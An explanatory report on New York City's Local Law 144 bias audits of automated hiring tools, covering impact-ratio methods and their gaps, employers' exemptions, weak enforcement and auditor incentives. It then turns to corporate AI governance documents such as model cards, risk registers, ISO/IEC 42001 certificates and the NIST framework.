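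The direction of the gaps doesn't show how much of them is due to chance. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results containing a ratio below 0.8, the tool favoured White applicants over some other group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The other 59% had no clear pattern. A mixture of real disparities and chance could produce these figures, but the audits don't contain enough information to separate the two.

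Far more of the audits, 83%, were missing some race or sex information, and several had more applicants of unknown background than of known. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the team calculated the bounds described above. It found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they divided in the same proportions as the known applicants.

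Each percentage is the share of ratios that could be below the line, given the published data, not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Both assume that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group. The 70% figure also rests on an assumption that can't be true of two groups at once, since the same 50 people can't all be women and all be men. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. They preferred it partly because earlier research suggested that people who withhold their race differ from those who state it, which would also undermine the milder assumption. The 28% figure, though still large, seems fairer to quote.

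Some auditors and vendors drew confident conclusions anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit gave no applicant numbers. One auditor certified that tools had "passed" even though race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that firm recorded a fail. The paper's references identify the firm as BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues wrote their argument that an audit should end in a pass or a fail. A pass or fail is easier to read than a page of ratios, but it can hide how little the auditor knew about the applicants.

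### Whose applications the auditor counts

Three quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used historical records of some kind, and 16% used test data. The team could not tell which kind of data the rest used.

Auditors may pool historical data from several employers. According to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*, an employer that already uses the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data. The rule does not specify how much data the employer must provide.

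Pooling data from several employers can hide one employer's results. Suppose a large company runs 900 men and 900 women through a tool and advances half of each group. A small company with a different cut-off runs 100 men and 100 women through the same tool and advances 50 men and 20 women. The small company's impact ratio is 0.4. In the pooled data, the tool has advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.94, and the small company may publish that figure on its careers page. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

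The researchers also found many identical figures in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering tools from the vendor HireVue and all done by the same auditing firm. The cause may have been legal pooling of data, but the researchers could not establish this. An applicant who looked up all four companies might think the tool had been checked four separate times, when some of the figures probably came from a single analysis.

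Test data raise a different problem, because the result depends on how the auditor creates them. In the running case, she has to make up applicants or borrow them. She could take 500 real CVs and submit each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The impact ratio will then be close to 1 unless the model reacts to names. Or she could write CVs that reflect how men's and women's careers really differ, with more of the women having taken years out to care for children. A tool that marks down career gaps will then produce a lower ratio for women. Both methods seem to satisfy the rule. Cen and Alur note that it gives no guidance on creating test data beyond requiring the auditor to explain how she did it.

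Some published audits fell well short of either method. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios don't measure the tool's bias. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. A third audit, also based only on test data, came with a dashboard that showed every result in green.

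The rule also doesn't specify when or where the data must come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report population breakdowns that made them doubt whether the applicants were from New York. They run audits at Eticas, a company that sells auditing software, and recommend restricting audits to New York hiring data from the previous twelve months. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 audits that appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits they replaced. Few if any gave enough detail about the tool's version to show whether it had changed between audits.

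Finally, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to Mondaq, the summary must still give the group's numbers and the reason for excluding it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compared the 2% threshold with census figures for New York City. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders fall far below it, as do American Indians and Alaska Natives. People of two or more races make up about 3.4% of the city, but the women among them make up about 1.8% and the men about 1.6%. If the applicants matched the census, an auditor could leave both groups out of the comparisons that combine sex and race.

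The 2% threshold can exclude groups large enough to give reliable ratios, although its usual defence is that small groups give unreliable ones. In a sample of 2,000 applicants, 2% is 40 people, and excluding a group that size is reasonable. In a pooled sample of 500,000, it is 10,000 people, as many as in the example above where the result was beyond doubt. A minimum number of applicants would serve the stated purpose better, and regulators could set one without changing the formula.

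### What the formula omits

For tools that produce scores, the formula ignores the employer's own cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the employer in the running case, and 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.96. But the employer reads only applications that score above 70, and 200 men and 120 women score that high, so the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.6.

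An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can avoid this by calculating selection rates at that score. But when dozens of employers use a vendor's scores with different cut-offs, the auditor has no single cut-off to use. Gerchick and colleagues suggest reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would let any employer look up the disparity at its own cut-off.

The formula also doesn't measure whether the score predicts good work. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would do very well on impact ratio but be useless for hiring. A test of lifting strength for warehouse work might have a poor ratio for women and still be a sensible test. Under American employment law, a low ratio raises a suspicion of discrimination, which the employer can answer by showing that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. New York's law requires the ratio but doesn't include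 this second step of justifying the test.

That second step is arguably the more important. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, treats it as the basic legal question about any hiring tool: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In the running example, an auditor would need to know whether people who score 80 are better at customer service than people who score 60. The employer can't find out from its own hires alone if it never hires anyone who scores below 70.

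A tool can have an impact ratio of 1 and still treat individuals unfairly. For example, it might select the best-qualified men and choose the same proportion of women at random. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also warn about proxies, such as languages spoken, that let a model in effect infer an applicant's ethnicity. They recommend counterfactual tests, in which the auditor changes one detail of an application and checks whether the score changes. These tests can reveal bias that the impact ratio misses. If the model is changed, a bias that appeared in one of these measures may appear in the other instead.

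The required comparisons leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may add other groups, but nearly all the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection reported only the required ones. The applicant with a four-year gap in her CV may have been ill during those years. If the tool marks down everyone with such a gap, it will reject disabled applicants at a higher rate, and an audit that sorts people only by race and sex won't show this. Adding disability to the formula would be hard because many applicants have good reason not to disclose one, so even more data would be missing than for race.

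The ratio also doesn't cover what people do before and after the tool runs. Suppose the tool advances 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9. Recruiters then interview 40% of the men and 32% of the women who got through, a ratio of 0.8. Neither stage breaks the four-fifths rule, but 20% of the men and 14.4% of the women who applied get an interview, a ratio of 0.72 for the whole process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that in their own audits, human decisions after the tool often significantly changed the outcome.

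The audit also doesn't compare the tool with hiring without it. If the employer's recruiters had an impact ratio of 0.6 when they read every CV themselves, a tool with a ratio of 0.75 is an improvement, even though it fails the four-fifths rule. New York doesn't require an audit of recruiters who work without such a tool, so an employer could drop the software because of a bad result and end up treating applicants worse.

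### The case for the ratio

People use the method despite these gaps partly because it is cheap. The auditor needs only the tool's results and the group each applicant belongs to. She doesn't need the model's code, or records of who turned out to be a good employee, which may take years to collect. Cen and Alur doubt that this kind of audit needs more access than the ability to submit applications and see the results, because the law concerns outcomes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say their software performs the audit at a fraction of the cost of a manual one. They sell the software, but the claim is plausible because the calculation is mostly division.

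The calculation in a bias audit is easy to repeat, which is important for systems that change. An employer that has automated it could run it every week, and no ethics board could review a system that often. New York lawmakers chose to require the calculation once a year, but the formula can be applied more frequently.

The results are also roughly comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits from eleven firms into one dataset because every firm calculated the same few quantities. Even so, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition doesn't allow. Most of these came from one firm, which combined data in a way that sometimes led it to use a comparison group that didn't have the highest rate. Auditors can interpret even this short formula differently, so a more sophisticated measure would need much tighter instructions.

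The other traditional argument for the impact ratio is that it has legal meaning. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 knows it may have a problem, because courts, agencies and personnel departments have used the four-fifths rule since 1978. This argument became weaker on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the federal guidelines containing the rule "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of employment discrimination law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

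The EEOC has since approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December. Federal law still makes employers liable for practices with unequal effects, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. A low ratio could therefore still count against an employer in court, although the EEOC no longer uses 0.8 as the threshold. Before the vote, the National Law Review quoted the EEOC's summary of the plan, which said other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

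New York requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't specify what it should be, so its audits don't depend on the federal threshold. However, the city's rule requires auditors to use the race and sex categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year, and on 8 December the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Auditors can presumably keep using the old categories, but the city will probably have to write them into its own rule.

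## Which systems get audited, and who checks the audits

Local Law 144 leaves each employer to decide whether the law applies to its tool, without filing a form or getting anyone's approval. Most of the published New York audits exist because an employer decided that it did. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply publishes nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether it made that decision, has no tool, or is breaking the law.

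### Three tests for "substantially assist"

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software whose score, ranking or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, counts a tool as doing this if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, including by a person.

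DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, gives an example of each. In the first, CV-screening software alone determines who gets an interview. In the second, the software and human reviewers both score applicants, and the software's scores count for more. In the third, people choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

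All three tests depend on what the employer does with the output, so two employers with identical software can differ in whether they need an audit. The employer in the running case rejects everyone who scores below 70. It relies solely on the score for those applicants, so it needs an audit and has to publish information about the tool. Suppose a second employer uses the same model with the same instructions, but the score counts for only 30% of an applicant's total. A recruiter's ratings of experience and the cover letter count for 35% each. The score is not the heaviest criterion and isn't used to overrule anyone, so the second employer can conclude that it needs no audit and has nothing to publish, even though the same applicant would get the same score at both companies.

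A tool's stated weight can also misrepresent its influence. Suppose the second employer's recruiters give nearly everyone between 60 and 70 on both ratings, while the model's scores run from 20 to 95. The two ratings together can then separate those applicants by at most 7 points, while the model's score can separate them by 22.5. The model mostly determines who ranks highest, despite having the smallest weight. The city's rule refers to how the employer weights the output, not how much the output changes the ranking, so an employer that wants to avoid an audit can easily read it as exempting the tool.

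Employers can avoid the audit requirement in other ways. The rule covers software only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their importance, which excludes a scoring formula that someone wrote by hand. It also covers only people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't apply to software that searches for people to invite. If the employer in the running case asked its model for a paragraph about each CV instead of a score, it could argue that a paragraph is not a "simplified output", though it isn't clear whether that argument would succeed.

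Coverage can also change while the software stays the same. If the second employer cuts its recruiters' hours and raises the model's weight to 40%, with 30% for each rating, the law applies from that day, but nobody outside the company would know.

A narrow definition usefully keeps the law from covering every program with any influence on hiring, including spreadsheets and junk-mail filters, which New York's lawmakers deliberately excluded. Its tests also give employers a reason to rely less on the software. But the city doesn't see the weights unless it asks for them, so an employer can get the exemption by describing its process differently without changing it.

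### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), investigated how much employers were publishing. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, roughly as long as a determined applicant might.

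The study found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit. Fewer than a third of the documents they took for audit reports were actually audit reports.

An audit rate of about 5% sounds like mass disobedience, but the study can't show that. A compliance rate would be

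compliance rate = covered employers that complied ÷ employers the law covers

and nobody knows the bottom number. Of the 391 employers, 267 had jobs open in the city, and 14 of those had published an audit. If the law covered only those 14, every covered employer had published one. If it covered 200, then 7% had. The same searches fit both.

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or was never required. They list seven possible explanations, some legal and others not. The employer may have no such tool, or may have one but not know about the law. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It may have sent its notices by email or post, where the students couldn't see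 them, or put the documents somewhere hard to find.

The researchers also asked the employers, with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers had no way to check whether those answers were true.

The sample probably makes publication look more common than it was, because the researchers included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search. Most of the sample came from large internship providers and employers that hire Cornell graduates. Companies that recruit Cornell graduates may use different software from those that hire warehouse workers, and the study provides little evidence about companies that hire warehouse workers.

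### Why 96% and 53% can both be right

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of individual impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures don't conflict, because a single audit can include many ratios.

The 96% figure doesn't quite match the paper's own count of nine low ratios out of 386, which would put about 98% above the line. At a rate of nine in 386, about 42% of full audits would be expected to contain a low ratio, which is still not far from 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also counted an audit's comparisons by sex and by race as separate sets of results, and found a low ratio in 23% of the sets.

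Both counts cover only published audits, so neither describes the tools that employers in New York use. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below four-fifths for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios in two categories and didn't answer when the researchers asked why.

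That is decent evidence that some employers hide bad results, but others publish them. More than half of the published audits in the larger collection contained at least one low ratio. Some companies also do more than the law requires. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

### The state checks the city

Null compliance protects only employers that publish nothing, because anyone can compare a published document with the rule. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how well DCWP had made these comparisons between July 2023 and June 2025.

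The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. One company may account for several of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

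The Comptroller's count is easy to believe because outsiders could see some of the gaps. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits they collected.

DCWP had a written procedure for these reviews, the Enforcement Workbook, and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found DCWP used neither when it judged possible violations. Checking only whether a procedure existed would have missed this.

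The agency relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer it was about. The agency had received very few complaints and hadn't tried to find out why. Most applicants would have no reason to complain, since they don't know whether software rejected them or how much it influenced the decision.

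Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, had given the agency's side to the City Council that June in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. She said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and noted that there had been few complaints. In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP added that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because of null compliance, DCWP would see no such evidence whether violations were rare or common, at least among employers that published nothing.

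Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to look for violations proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller said the law allows this and the agency rarely tried it. DCWP's one organised review took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

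### What followed in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Employers whose violations draw no complaints therefore remained about as hard to catch as before.

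Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. The agency now has a Research and Analytics Division for investigations that depend on data, according to WilmerHale, which advises companies in the city to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

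Actual enforcement cases are harder to find. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to take comfort from it. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public during the year, though there may have been some, since the agency can settle with a company before it files anything. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

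The new commissioner has the means to check more audits, but it is less clear whether he can identify the missing ones. The three tests still let each employer decide for itself whether it needs an audit, and an investigator has to learn how a company weighs its scores before she can say that it broke the law.

### Who pays, and what publishing costs

An employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The city's rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule has no provision on the fee, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year can count as independent.

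Before the city adopted the rule, one member of the public warned in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that auditors have economic interests of their own and might favour large clients. He pointed out that financial auditors must themselves follow rules. This concern is stronger where auditors have more choices to make. Cen and Alur note that the city's rule leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Without anyone lying, an employer can look for an auditor who chooses a scope that suits the employer.

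Employers have a reason to avoid publishing poor audit results, even though Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit any result. Anyone suing under other laws can use a published impact ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and a good ratio doesn't guarantee the employer protection.

Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more than breaking the audit law, which would cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for violations every day for a year. Their example doesn't really support this, because the company paid only $365,000 in a 2023 settlement over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

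The likelihood of paying probably matters more than the amount. Suppose an employer's lawyer thinks that publishing a bad audit carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $400,000, and that hiding it carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected cost is $20,000 for publishing and $1,000 for hiding. The city would have to raise the chance of the fine to 20% to make the two equal. These numbers are invented, but a real lawyer would also consider a fine unlikely, because there has been hardly any known enforcement. The federal retreat from the four-fifths rule may have made publishing somewhat less risky, though private plaintiffs can still use the figures.

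The same difficulty arises when audits are due for yearly renewal. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have dropped the tool, moved outside the definition, hidden the new audit or never bought one.

### Whether a better design would help

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system there, industrial plants had to hire and pay private firms to measure their emissions, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

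For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

This is much stronger evidence than anything available about AI audits, because the plants that got the new arrangement were chosen at random. The trial doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough, since it changed payment, assignment and checking together.

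New York could copy parts of Gujarat's system fairly easily because the market is small. Three firms wrote more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The city could collect the fees and draw each auditor's name from a list. Checking the audits would be harder because a second auditor would need the original applicant records, and the employer could still choose what to hand over. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions, so an accurate reading could show that a plant was breaking the law, whereas New York sets no limit for the impact ratio. An employer that has decided its tool isn't covered would never ask for an auditor.

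The best-known case of an AI audit changing products dates from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The software guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates with the companies' names. Nobody had hired them, and they didn't need the companies' permission to publish.

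*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified about 31% and 23% of those women.

That comparison makes it plausible that publicity caused much of the improvement, but it isn't a randomised trial. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos on the same photographs, so those two may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The three named companies may have been preparing new versions anyway, or may have tuned them to the kind of photographs in the test.

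The companies in that audit controlled their own models and could fix them. New York places the duty to audit on employers, most of whom rent their software from a vendor. An employer that dislikes its ratio can change its cut-off, complain to the vendor or leave, but it can't retrain the vendor's model. Applicants can't easily compare employers, because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both recommend one, but it would leave out every employer that thinks itself exempt. If the city also kept a register of tools, as some governments do for their own AI, it could require those employers to state which exemption they were claiming, and an investigator could then check the claim.

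Successive New York audits rarely identify the tool's version, so it is hard to tell from them whether audits improve products. A better impact ratio in 2024 could come from a better tool or from a different set of applicants.

The clearest change in behaviour that Wright and colleagues found was at a company that told them it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. If the law has any effect, they think it will most likely come from this kind of reconsideration, because an employer that must measure a tool may ask whether it needs the tool at all.

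## Governance documents and what staff do with them

An investigator who wants to know how a company weighs its hiring scores will start by asking for its documents. Most AI systems never get a bias audit and many never reach a review board, but large companies usually keep some written record of each system they know they have. How much the investigator learns depends on who wrote the documents, what they knew at the time, and whether they wrote before or after the decision.

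### From policy to risk register

The table lists the main documents in roughly the order in which an organisation produces or collects them.

| Document | Who writes it | Evidence behind it | Main readers | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Legal and compliance staff | Laws, standards, other companies' policies | All staff | Whether a project needs review |
| System inventory | A central office | Forms that each team fills in | Compliance staff, regulators | Which systems get an assessment |
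| Impact assessment | The team that wants the system | Plans, the model card, sometimes a trial | Review board | Whether to launch, and on what conditions |
| Model card | The provider | The provider's own tests | Buyers, researchers | Whether to buy the model, and for what |
| Risk register | Risk managers and each system's owner | Assessments, audits, past incidents | Senior managers | Whether to accept a risk or pay to reduce it |
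| Management-system certificate | An outside certification body | Interviews and a sample of records | Customers, regulators, courts | Whether to do business with the company |

A policy sets out what counts as AI, which uses need approval and who gives it. Loose wording can let staff avoid a review. If the employer in the running case requires a review of any system that "makes decisions about people", the hiring team could argue that its tool is exempt because it only produces scores. Some policies barely cover difficult issues such as bias. New York's state AI policy had eight pages but only two sentences on managing bias when the State Comptroller audited the state government's use of AI in 2025. The audit found the state's central guidance and oversight inadequate, according to Government Technology.

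The inventory of AI systems may be the most important document to get right, because nobody assesses a system that isn't on it. Systems are easy to leave out. For instance, a department that switches on an AI feature in software it already pays for may not think of it as a new system.

The team that writes the impact assessment usually wants the project to go ahead, so it has a reason to understate the dangers. The hiring team, for example, could answer a question about whom the tool could harm by writing that some groups may be affected and recruiters will monitor the results. Or it could run the tool on 400 old applications and report that people with long career gaps score nine points lower on average. Both answers complete the form, but only the second gives the review board specific evidence for a decision.

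Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 and asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people. The employer can learn from a card how the model performed on the provider's tests, but not how it will score CVs against a cut-off of 70. The most useful line may be a restriction on use. If the card rules out employment decisions, the engineers should know that before they build anything.

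Risk registers often turn judgements into numbers by rating each danger from 1 to 5 on two scales:

risk score = likelihood × severity

Suppose the hiring manager rates the danger of wrongly rejecting disabled applicants at 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which gives a score of 12. Company rules require a director's signature for anything above 10. The manager then cites the board's condition that a recruiter read every fiftieth rejected application, lowers the likelihood to 2 and gets a score of 8, so no director has to sign. But a recruiter who reads one rejection in 50 can catch only about one in 50 wrongful rejections, unless what she finds leads the team to fix the tool. The real risk may therefore have fallen by only 2%, although the score in the register fell by a third.

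Senior managers may not be able to spot the problem. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked 975 top executives in 21 countries to pick suitable controls for five AI risks. On average, 12% answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, whose departments typically keep the registers, the figure was 11%. EY decided which answers were correct and sells advice on the subject, so the scores may partly measure disagreement with EY.

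### What providers leave out

A deployer can only pass on what its provider discloses. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they publish about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release.

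The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The score is also not a safety rating, since a company could earn a high one by fully describing a dangerous model.

For the employer, the most serious omission is probably the lack of information about use after release. Other companies may already have found that the model gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, but the employer can't learn this from the provider, which publishes nothing about how its model performs for customers.

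### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the same family of management standards as ISO 9001, which covers quality. To be certified, an employer first chooses a scope, which can be the whole company or a single department. It must then adopt an AI policy and set up the required roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and how staff report concerns. The employer records which controls it applies and why it left out the others.

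A certification body then sends auditors, who first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. They return later to interview staff and sample records. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. The certificate is much better evidence than a policy alone because an outsider has checked that the procedures exist and that staff followed them, at least in the cases sampled. The company pays for this check, as employers in New York pay for their bias audits.

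None of this shows that the hiring tool is safe or fair. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio, maximum error rate or required security test, and the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a bias audit produces an impact ratio of 0.6, and managers record the figure, discuss it and accept it under those criteria, the management system has worked as designed. An old criticism of ISO 9001 is that a company could get a certificate for making a useless product, provided it made every unit to the same specification.

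Customers should also check the scope of a certification. An employer could have the department that runs its customer-service chatbot certified, leave out recruitment, and still describe itself as certified on its careers page.

Such certificates can still be associated with better results. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their pollution more than the others did, even after accounting for each site's earlier record. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. It would be harder because American regulators already collected data on plants' emissions, whereas no regulator collects the impact ratios of hiring tools.

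### What it means to follow the NIST framework

A claim to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is weaker evidence than a certificate because nobody has to check it. The framework lists 72 outcomes under four headings that an organisation can work towards, such as having a way to inventory AI systems, or evaluating fairness and documenting the results. NIST says the list isn't a checklist and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

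An employer that claims to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may test its tool every month against written limits, or its compliance officer may have spent a single afternoon matching NIST's headings to existing company policies. A customer who wants to know which should ask for the evidence behind two or three of the framework's outcomes. An employer that has evaluated fairness, for example, can produce the figures, the date and a description of the applicants.

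The flexibility of NIST's guidance is deliberate and useful. A small firm with one chatbot can adopt only the ten outcomes that matter to it, and a bank can add the guidance to the model checks it already runs. The flexibility becomes a problem when a reader, or a Colorado court deciding whether a company took reasonable care, treats the company's claim to follow the guidance as if it were a test result.

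### An inventory built from self-reports

New York City, which requires private employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, has no complete list of its own AI tools. The State Comptroller's first review of how the city managed AI covered the years 2019 to 2022 and a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The Comptroller's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026.

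According to Smart Cities Dive, New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from the first audit. These were to adopt a single framework, identify gaps in policy and set up an effective governance structure. The office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The previous October, it had written in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) that it expected to publish new or updated policy documents and training materials "imminently".

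The inventory depends on agencies to report their own tools, and some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also found that people in city government still didn't agree on what counts as AI. A team that doesn't consider its software AI has no reason to report it, just as an employer has no reason to publish bias audit results if it thinks Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

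The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That may well be progress, but the count would also rise if agencies bought more tools and still left out the same share of them.

An auditor could estimate how many tools are missing from the agencies' list by compiling a second list, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose agencies report 80 tools. The auditor goes through purchasing records, without looking at the agencies' list, and finds 50 tools, 30 of which the agencies also reported. That is 60%, so the total is probably about 80 ÷ 0.6, or 133. The real total would be higher if some kinds of tool tend to be missing from both lists, as free chatbots would be, because staff can use them without buying anything.

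New York State has had similar trouble. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) described gaps in what state bodies had reported for the state's AI inventory. In a 2025 audit, the state Comptroller had predicted that the inventory would miss some uses, partly because training for agencies was "non-existent". The gaps appeared even though the state had revised its policy in response to the audit.

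The City Council has taken a different approach and required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing further. If its staff can inspect purchasing records and agencies' computer systems, the city will no longer have to rely on what agencies choose to report.

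### What practitioners tell researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what staff inside companies do with these documents. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems. These include Hadley and colleagues' interviews about review boards. "Responsible AI" is the industry's general name for work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

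This work has become more routine. In studies from before 2023, documentation was often missing, and fairness testing happened when one enthusiast pushed for it or after a public embarrassment. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, standard procedures and internal databases of user-reported failures. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards staff performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

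Staff still often lack the knowledge to do the work well, a problem reported in more than 120 of the studies. In one, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results to defend the model. In another, people tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. That would achieve little in the running example, because the model could still give lower scores to people with career gaps, which more women than men have.

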